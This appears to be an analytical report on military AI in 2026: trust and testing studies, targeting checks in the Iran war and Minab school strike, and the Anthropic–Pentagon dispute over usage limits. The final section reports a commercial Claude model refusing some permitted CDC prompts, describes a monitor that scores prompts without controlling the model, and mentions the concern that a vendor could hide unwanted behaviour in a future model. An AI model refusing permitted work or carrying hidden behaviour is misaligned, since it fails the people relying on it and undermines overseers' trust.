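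They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same as the civilians' 45.1 per cent. If the cadets' figure were right, it would mean that whatever protects them from bad advice doesn't make them readier to take good advice, but it is probably too high. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, and they count 516. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer in such a trial hasn't rejected the advice.

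Higher-ranking officers say they care about what tests measure. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which each person rates a series of imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate each feature's effect separately. The officers imagined a large war against an equally strong enemy and rated their trust in each system on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

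| Feature of the AI system | Compared with | Change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest accuracy | Moderate accuracy | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Used to collect intelligence | Used for strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |
| Fully autonomous | Control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Highest level of civilian casualties | Two or fewer | −0.31 |

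The casualty effect is the largest partly because the two casualty levels are so far apart, so the table doesn't rank what officers value. Officers trusted AI that shared control with a person more than manually operated AI, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible. They trusted AI under American regulation about as much as AI under international regulation, which suggests that they saw some outside limits as a reason to trust a system.

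However, the amount of testing was not one of the nine features. Lushenko told the officers how accurate each system was, whereas in service they would have to trust a tester's assessment. The experiment suggests that officers want reliable AI, but it does not show whether a test report would convince them that a system is reliable.

### From trust to use

Saying that you trust a system is different from using it. Lushenko (2023) argues in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve systems they don't trust, and calls this a serious problem. An officer might do so because a superior has ordered it, or because every alternative looks worse. If this is common, low trust won't keep a system out of service, although it might still affect how people use it.

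Supporters of the trust argument can cite an anecdote from the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis of Yemen in 2024, when a warship's captain reportedly delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler heard this from one unnamed Navy officer, and gives neither the ship's name nor the captain's account. It's also unclear whether anyone had tested the update, or whether the ship was worse off without it. Steckler blames missing doctrine and training, not missing tests. A captain might reasonably refuse to change a ship's software in the middle of a missile campaign even if the update had an excellent test record.

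The Army's pairing of Apaches with Shadow drones is a better-documented case of disuse. The Shadow had already flown hundreds of thousands of hours, mostly gathering intelligence for ground brigades. A former operator told Steckler that infantry units had seen it as a "valued asset" and aviation units as "just a liability". It took too long to launch, couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could handle, and gave busy helicopter crews more work. One company commander left the drones behind because better surveillance aircraft were already available in the war zone. After so many flights, the Army knew how reliable the Shadow was, but the drone suited aviation units' work badly. A realistic trial with Apache crews might have revealed this early, but a favourable test from its earlier job would not have made them want it.

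Soldiers also use tools that nobody has tested, and convenience can be enough to bring such tools into wide use. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025) describes "shadow" adoption, in which units use commercial or open-source AI without going through formal channels, for example to draft intelligence summaries. American soldiers did much the same with commercial GPS receivers in the 1990s. Ukrainian troops coordinated over WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient, until the government banned Telegram on state-issued devices in September 2024 over fears that Russia could exploit it. Kreps recommends giving soldiers approved tools that do the same jobs. Without a tested option, soldiers may use untested tools more.

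### When trust goes wrong

Too much trust in AI can harm a commander, as can too little. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, treats unchecked automation bias as the chief danger when people and machines work together. The usual example of this bias is the Patriot missile crews of 2003.

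Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than your own judgment. Kahn and colleagues argue that it can be just as harmful but attracts less attention, partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. As an example, they say the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification of the Iranian airliner. If Ding is right to blame the ship's display, the crew had more trouble reading the computer's output than trusting it, and a better test record would not have helped them.

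An invented example shows why more trust in an AI tool isn't always better. Suppose an analyst identifies vehicles correctly 80 per cent of the time, day or night, while the tool is right 90 per cent of the time by day and 60 per cent at night. Half the work is at night. An analyst who ignores the tool gets 80 per cent right, one who always follows it gets 75 per cent, and one who follows it only by day gets 85 per cent. If testers find the weakness at night, an analyst who always followed the tool may become less ready to use it for half the work, but will get more identifications right overall by ignoring it at night.

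This is why researchers speak of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is in the current conditions. If a certificate showed only the 75 per cent average, a sensible analyst would drop a useful tool, and if it showed only "passed", a less careful analyst could rely on the tool all night.

The certificate itself may make people complacent. In the civilian experiment, people relied slightly more on an AI described as extensively tested, although its advice was no better. That was reasonable given what the researchers had told them, but it means a label can increase reliance even when the system is no more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Users of a good system may therefore stop checking its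 advice, whether or not it has a certificate.

Nobody in these studies gave one group of soldiers a real certificate and then tracked for months whether they checked less. In the cadet experiment, cadets always had to give their own answer before they received any advice, so it couldn't detect one of the most likely forms of complacency, failing to notice a threat because the machine raised no alarm. Answering first is probably a useful safeguard, though it takes time that a crew under missile attack may not have.

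Kreps proposes common rules for acting on an AI's stated confidence. A high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium one would go to a person for review, and a low one would require more intelligence. These rules would stop allied units from treating the same output differently. But they work only if identifications that the system scores as 95 per cent certain are right about 95 per cent of the time. If the scores are wrong, the rules remove human review from cases where the system is confidently mistaken. Testers would have to check the scores again whenever the model or the enemy's behaviour changed.

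### Familiarity, training and orders

Another possible explanation is that soldiers use the tools they know, the ones they have trained on and the ones their superiors tell them to use, and that test results matter little. Most people who tried GenAI.mil probably hadn't read an evaluation of it first. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation could also instruct personnel, through its standing procedures, to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, which would make the error the organisation's rather than the operator's.

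Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI varied more with people's background in AI than with how its testing was described. They measured background by scoring each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. After adjustment for other factors, participants with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to follow AI, while a lot seems to make them more selective. A short introductory course could therefore leave soldiers with the riskiest level of knowledge.

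The comparison isn't quite fair to testing. The researchers assigned the description at random, so they can say it caused the extra 1.7 points. They measured people's background but didn't assign it, so its apparent effect may reflect other differences between people. The fall at the top of the scale is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

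A field trial could separate the explanations. The Army could give the same targeting aid to several dozen similar units under the same orders, and randomly decide whether each unit receives detailed test results, including the conditions in which the aid failed, and, separately, whether it receives extra training. Researchers would record how often crews used the aid and how often they followed it when it was right and when it was wrong. If test results matter, the units that received them should use the aid more where it works well and less where it works poorly. If training or familiarity matters more, the results alone should change little. To learn whether units use the aid only because of orders, the Army could later make it optional and see which units keep using it.

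Testing and training may depend on each other. An instructor can't teach a crew when to doubt a system unless somebody has found out where it fails. This would fit Steckler's account of the warship, where training might have reassured the captain only if the trainers had something reassuring to report.

### Why breadth of use matters

Two theories of military innovation suggest that a force gains more from using a technology widely than from having it first. Under Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, how fast a military adopts a technology depends on both its money and its ability to reorganise. An army can buy drones in a year and still need several more years to retrain units, rewrite tactics and decide who commands the drones. Jeffrey Ding argues that analysts commit an "innovation fallacy" when they judge a country by what it invents and neglect its capacity to spread technology through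 ordinary organisations.

Steckler uses both theories to explain why buying AI will not by itself transform the US military. The Replicator programme, for example, delivered drones to units without new doctrine on how to fight with them. Kane and Chaudhry similarly expect AI to stay within a few enthusiastic offices unless the Pentagon builds the workforce, computing capacity and testing needed to spread it.

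If the goal is for most soldiers to use AI, testing has to persuade the reluctant majority, since enthusiasts will use it anyway. But in the civilian experiment, the description of testing had the least effect on reluctant people. Reluctant soldiers may need to see the system work for themselves, in exercises where it sometimes fails and they learn to notice the failures. The cadets' results offer some hope, because they responded to the description even though they were less convinced than the civilians that AI is more accurate than people.

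Wide use also spreads any fault that testers missed. If every brigade uses a model that mistakes a certain kind of lorry for a missile launcher, the error affects all of them instead of a single platoon, and an enemy who discovers it can exploit it everywhere at once.

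## Do legal and ethical limits on targeting cost military effectiveness?

Once soldiers trust a targeting tool, it can propose strikes faster than people can check them. Hegseth told American generals in September 2025 that they would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". People who share his view object that enemy targets escape during the checks, while those who defend the limits say they help prevent missiles from hitting the wrong building, friendly aircraft from being shot down, and the loss of support at home and abroad. How much a check reduces military effectiveness depends mostly on whether the target will still be there when the check ends.

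### Where a strike has to wait

Under American targeting doctrine, as Kane and Chaudhry summarise it, staff must positively identify the target before a strike. They also estimate the collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and their property, and weigh it against military necessity. Lawyers review the case, and a commander decides.

Suppose the target is a rocket launcher parked near a block of flats. Identifying it may mean waiting for a second drone to pass over. The strike may need a smaller bomb because of the damage estimate, which means finding another aircraft. The lawyer may need only a few minutes if the file is complete. The commander may have ten other requests waiting, and getting through them can easily take longer than the decision itself.

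AI mostly shortens the search for a target, so checking the target becomes a larger share of the total time. If finding a launcher takes an hour and checking it takes 15 minutes, the checks take up a fifth of the time. If software finds the launcher in one minute, the checks take up nearly all of the time. Commanders then see human approval as the bottleneck, even though the checks take no longer than before.

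Many strikes are not delayed in this way. The US military attacks fixed sites mostly from lists it has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the lists, and reviewers check each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Most of that work can be finished before a war begins, when it does not slow operations.

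Reviewers can also work in parallel. Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials have set a goal of making 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with the Maven Smart System. Meeting that goal would take about 167 reviewers working at once if each target took ten minutes to review, or six if each took 20 seconds. For fixed targets, the limit therefore mainly requires more staff rather than more time, provided enough staff are available.

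Close-in missile defence is too fast for a human to approve each shot. An anti-ship missile covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds at 300 metres per second, and in just over two seconds at 900. Many warships carry guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by themselves once the crew has switched them to automatic. Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised defences of this kind from its senior review. People still exercise judgment, but earlier, when they decide where and when to switch the gun on.

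The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show what can happen when that earlier judgment is poor. Afterwards, the US Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot shot, which Hawley thought took the system out of the fight. A limit that commanders improvise after an accident may slow operations more than a better one designed beforehand.

### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposed munitions and lines of attack.

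The force struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Kane and Chaudhry calculate that the opening tempo was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, collects the best public evidence for the value of this speed in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said AI had compressed processes that once took hours or days into seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. If that is right, the faster warnings probably saved aircraft. But warning a pilot about a missile doesn't require a collateral damage estimate, so the limits on targeting had never delayed these warnings.

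AI's contribution to the first day's pace is less clear. Kane and Chaudhry write that CENTCOM used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise the roughly 1,000 targets. Albergotti's sources say that AI now helps mostly with unknown or moving targets, and that fixed sites came from the old lists. Some of the first day's total may therefore reflect years of planning.

According to Air Force Times, Maven was 60 per cent accurate in 2024, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

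Those figures are out of date, but they help explain what a check is for. Suppose that, at the 2024 rates, an analyst reviews 100 images in an hour and the software reviews 1,000. The analyst makes 84 correct identifications and 16 mistakes, while the software makes 600 correct identifications and 400 mistakes. The software produces about seven times as many correct identifications but 25 times as many mistakes, and a commander can't make good use of the correct ones until somebody has separated them from the mistakes.

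In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If Cooper was right, the campaign was by then held back by a shortage of known targets worth hitting, not by slow approvals. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

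Cooper disagrees about the result, saying the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days. With quicker approval, the force might also have hit more mobile launchers before they moved. The published totals count strikes but not the targets that escaped while someone was checking them, so outsiders can't measure how much the limits reduced military effectiveness.

### The Minab school

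On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other reports range from about 150 to 180. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war.

Reporters have established a good deal about how it happened:

- The missile was American. President Trump said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", but the next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.
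- The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and the site had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had gone up between the two between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the wall to 2015, with separate entrances added soon afterwards.
- American databases still listed the site as a Guards facility ten years later. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying it was a school.

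Intelligence officers are supposed to catch this kind of error by using newer imagery to update old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The report also says Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the agency. Nobody has said publicly who should have checked this target, or whether anyone did.

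AI's role in the strike is disputed. Critics suspected AI almost immediately, partly because the military had reportedly used Claude to plan the capture of Venezuela's president. Defense One (2026) responded that Claude was only one part of the larger Maven system. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile the target lists. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and that a simple internet search could have prevented it. Kane and Chaudhry also conclude that the evidence points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases more than to a discrete AI error.

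In September Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that partly blamed AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter relaying Bloomberg's investigation, says officials involved in the review listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The newsletter's headline names only AI, which goes well beyond what those officials said. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

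These accounts can be reconciled. Officers could have relied too heavily on Maven even if it didn't pick out the school. They may have assumed that a target on the screen had already gone through the checks that analysts used to make by hand. But the Pentagon has kept the review secret, so outsiders can't confirm this or test Palantir's denial.

By 26 November the Pentagon had not published the investigators' findings, which KEYT reports CENTCOM had had since April. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026), and members of Congress demanded the findings' release in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

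The military may have learned less from the strike than it could have. KEYT's sources say that analysts almost always carry out a broad review of all the imagery and other intelligence after a noteworthy strike, but nobody had ordered one by early July. This falls short of Hegseth's own standard, because he wants a force that learns from use faster than its enemies do. Kreps argues that accountability is essential to military effectiveness, because commanders who can't reconstruct a decision can't work out what went wrong. She wants every AI-assisted recommendation to include a record of its time, model version and supporting evidence.

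Sparing the school would not have required any change to the written limits on targeting. Experts told Albergotti that the military would have taken it off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. Checking would have barely slowed operations, since the building had stood behind its own wall for about ten years.

CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets. It has also worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relays another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the official databases. If these changes work, AI will make this limit easier to apply, which would weaken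 the case for relaxing it.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI tools lack features for protecting civilians because armed forces rarely ask for them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing work can make such errors faster.

The Pentagon had meanwhile been cutting the staff who might challenge them. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Current and former civilian-harm staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented casualties in Iran.

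Some serving officials consider the cuts a military mistake, regardless of the law. The Intercept (2026) quotes a Pentagon watchdog's report in which officials at the Joint Staff and the regional commands said that eliminating the programme "decreases readiness" and increases the risk to personnel and mission success. These officials run operations and have no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of limits on their own work. But this is their judgment, and The Intercept gives no measurement to support it.

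### Lavender

The most detailed account of a rushed human check comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that flagged some 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers put its error rate at 10 per cent and said that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

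If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. A 20-second look could catch very few of them, since most would also have been men. On this account, human approval took Israel almost no time and barely protected people who were wrongly listed.

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a statement that The Guardian published the same month, it said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly right, since the officers were describing what people did under pressure and the military was describing its rules. Records of how long each review took would do much to resolve the disagreement.

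Even if the officers' account is entirely accurate, it leaves open whether killing more junior militants in their homes brought Israel closer to winning. The officers said much less about that than about how quickly Israel could approve targets.

### Restraint in earlier wars

Researchers have studied how restraint affects a force more carefully in Afghanistan and Iraq than in any recent AI-assisted campaign. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the coalition commander in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on homes. He justified this with what he called "insurgent math", the idea that each innocent person killed creates ten new enemies.

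That ratio was a rule of thumb. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro (2010) tried to measure how civilian casualties affected insurgent violence. They used military records of more than 4,000 civilian casualties in Afghanistan between January 2009 and March 2010, and compared districts with similar prior trends in violence. A typical incident caused by coalition forces, with about two civilian casualties, led to six additional insurgent attacks in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

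The extra violence built up over weeks in the places where the casualties had occurred, which fits people joining or helping the insurgents out of revenge. Casualties elsewhere in the country did not increase attacks, although one would expect them to if propaganda drove the effect.

The same paper found no similar reaction in Iraq. Two years later, Condra and Shapiro reexamined Iraq in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), using detailed data from 2004 to 2009. They found that coalition killings of civilians did predict more insurgent attacks, and that insurgents' killings of civilians predicted fewer. The reaction against the coalition did not appear in areas with mixed populations. The effect therefore seems real but dependent on the place and the method used.

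Civilian casualties were not randomly assigned in either study. An offensive can kill civilians and also provoke attacks for other reasons, and comparing districts with similar histories only partly corrects for this.

There is also good evidence that limits on targeting can reduce military effectiveness. Jason Lyall, in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), studied Russian artillery fire in Chechnya from 2000 to 2005. Russian gunners often fired more or less at random, so he could compare shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled. Attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 per cent relative to the others. His design is arguably stronger than that of the Afghan study, because the selection of villages was closer to random. But it measures attacks over only a few months, and a force that stops attacks from a village by terrorising it may face more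 of them later or elsewhere.

The Joint Civilian Casualty Study (2010), which Lewis led with Sarah Sewall for the US military, examined whether restraint had hurt American forces in Afghanistan. Lewis has since written that tighter rules reduced civilian casualties without making operations less effective or raising coalition losses. The full study is classified, so outsiders can't check how it reached that result. United Nations figures are consistent with the claim about civilian casualties. Civilian deaths caused by coalition and Afghan government forces fell from 596 in 2009 to 440 in 2010, although many more foreign troops had arrived. Coalition deaths rose in the same year, but the extra troops and heavier fighting would have raised them under almost any rules.

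Many soldiers in Afghanistan were sure that the targeting rules were getting troops killed. They most often cited Ganjgal, where in September 2009 officers turned down repeated requests for artillery from an ambushed unit and five Americans died. A military investigation blamed negligent leadership in the operations centre. That partly clears the rules, but an officer who fears blame for civilian deaths may apply a rule more strictly than its author intended, and the people under fire can't tell whether the rule or the officer denied them support.

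### War between major powers

These results only partly apply to a war between the United States and China. An insurgency depends on villagers who choose whether to join it, hide it or inform on it. A major power recruits and pays its soldiers through the state, so civilian deaths from a stray missile would not add to its forces in the same way. McChrystal's reasoning would apply poorly to strikes on warships at sea, where there are few civilians to harm.

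A larger war would also make delay more dangerous. Against an enemy with thousands of missiles, a launcher that escapes during a 15-minute review may fire on an air base before anyone finds it again. Jamming could also cut the link to the lawyer or the commander. These risks are probably the best argument for letting junior officers or, in some places, the weapon itself approve strikes. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon has already lowered the level of command at which officers can authorise lethal force.

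Other reasons for restraint matter at least as much in a big war. Allies would still control bases and airspace, and might withdraw access after a massacre, as Senator Gallego warned. The sky would be crowded with friendly aircraft and drones, so identifying targets would protect the force's own crews. Both sides would use decoys heavily, and missiles fired at decoys would leave fewer to fire at ships.

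Domestic support is harder to link to any one limit. O'Connor reports that Trump and his vice president acknowledged that the Iran war had probably contributed to Republican defeats in the November 2026 midterm elections. Voters may have been reacting more to the war's length or costs than to Minab.

An invented example shows how checking targets can prevent bad strikes but also lose good ones. Suppose a force has 100 possible targets, of which 80 are real and 20 are mistakes, and uses one missile on each. If it fires at once, it makes 80 good strikes and 20 bad ones. If it checks first, a tenth of the targets escape during the delay, leaving 72 real ones and 18 mistakes. The reviewers catch 12 of the mistakes but wrongly reject two real targets, so the force makes 70 good strikes and 6 bad ones.

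With the check, the force makes ten fewer good strikes and 14 fewer bad ones. The check is worth having if a bad strike does at least 71 per cent as much harm as a good one does good. If the delay lets half the targets escape instead, and the reviewers do about as well as before, the force makes roughly 39 good strikes and 3 bad ones. For the check to be worth having in that case, a bad strike would have to do at least about 2.4 times as much harm as a good one does good.

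When missiles are scarce, the advantage shifts to the force that checks its targets before firing. With only 76 missiles, that force gets 70 good strikes despite losing a tenth of its targets, while the force that fires at once gets about 61. A long war between major powers could exhaust both sides' precision weapons, and the slower force would then destroy more of the enemy.

The example also shows why one rule for all targets is wasteful. Kreps describes two allied teams that receive the same images, one of which fires on the software's recommendation while the other waits for a person to decide. They duplicate their surveillance, waste fuel and miss their opportunity. She proposes that both use the same threshold, but a sensible threshold would differ between a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes and a building that will still be there next week.

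## Do limits set by AI companies weaken military systems?

AI companies limit what armed forces can do with their models in two ways. Their usage policies forbid certain tasks by contract, even though the model may be able to do them. The companies also train behaviour into the model itself, such as a tendency to refuse questions about violence, which can block tasks that the contract allows.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) describes the limits on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic trains the commercial model to follow human values, runs software that detects harmful use and sometimes intervenes, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a weaker monitor that gives prompts a risk score but can't change what the model does, and Anthropic can't see the scores.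 The military usage policy is "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The refusals came from the model's training, so deleting a clause from the usage policy would not have stopped them.

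### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic had good relations for most of 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

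That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a general rule. His AI strategy required the Department of War to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

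Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the Pentagon did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using this law would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

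Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

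The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March Lin suspended the measures before her, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. Contractors could then use Claude for other customers but not in their Pentagon work, and civilian agencies could keep using it, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of vendors authorised to supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

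On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

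The judges differ partly because the statute before Lin covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before Katsas covers sabotage by "any person". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The judges also read the history differently. Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. Lin attributed the refusals the CDC encountered to the commercial model, and found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic had resolved them.

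The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, so Claude was still excluded at the start of December.

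### Should a supplier have a veto?

The Pentagon's case is mainly about planning. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, supported the Pentagon in the appeal. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) describes the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on. A headquarters that builds its plans around Claude needs to know before a war starts which jobs Claude will do. A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" can be interpreted in different ways. For example, if software picks a target and an officer approves it in 20 seconds, the company and the commander could disagree about whether a human made the decision.

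Michael gave the courts two examples. He said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The leaders may have meant this as flexibility, but a ship's crew would have no time to call a supplier with a missile seconds away. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Lin found no evidence that it had tried to stop anything. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless accepted that a dispute over the operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

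Some critics of military AI also object to companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. He thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably not welcome the Pentagon's remedy, though, because they also argue that lowering safety thresholds to win a race with China would leave weaknesses for adversaries to exploit.

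Undisputed evidence before the Northern District of California showed that a deployed Claude model does not change and that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. Anthropic has to train a replacement to make any changes, and the Pentagon tests that replacement before use. This evidence contradicted the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Government lawyers eventually stopped defending the claim and conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

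The lawyers' fallback argument was that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version. This concern is harder to dismiss, because testers can establish so little about general-purpose models. But it applies to every vendor, and a looser contract would not reduce the risk. The lawyers themselves said that the risk existed whatever the contract allowed.

Anthropic's case is largely about performance. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and not from second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. The company doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons and feared that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. If Anthropic was right about the weapons, that ban reduces combat effectiveness little and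 may prevent friendly fire. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't settle whether a tool works, because using an unreliable tool can be lawful.

However, a judgment about reliability goes out of date quickly when new models appear every few months. It would also normally lead to a warning and a test rather than a ban, and the Pentagon could run its own trials and decide what counts as passing. Neither side appears to have published results for Claude in a fully autonomous weapon, so outsiders can't check who is right. Anthropic also said that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so even a more reliable Claude might not have ended the dispute.

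So far the limits themselves seem to have hindered the Pentagon little. The war on Iran began the day after the designation, and the ban on autonomous weapons did not stop the military from using Claude for targeting there, because people still approved the strikes. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that month that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If he was right, Anthropic was refusing two things that the Pentagon did not want to do. The ban on autonomous weapons would hinder the Pentagon if it later decided to use a model like Claude in a weapon that selects its own targets, which Directive 3000.09 permits.

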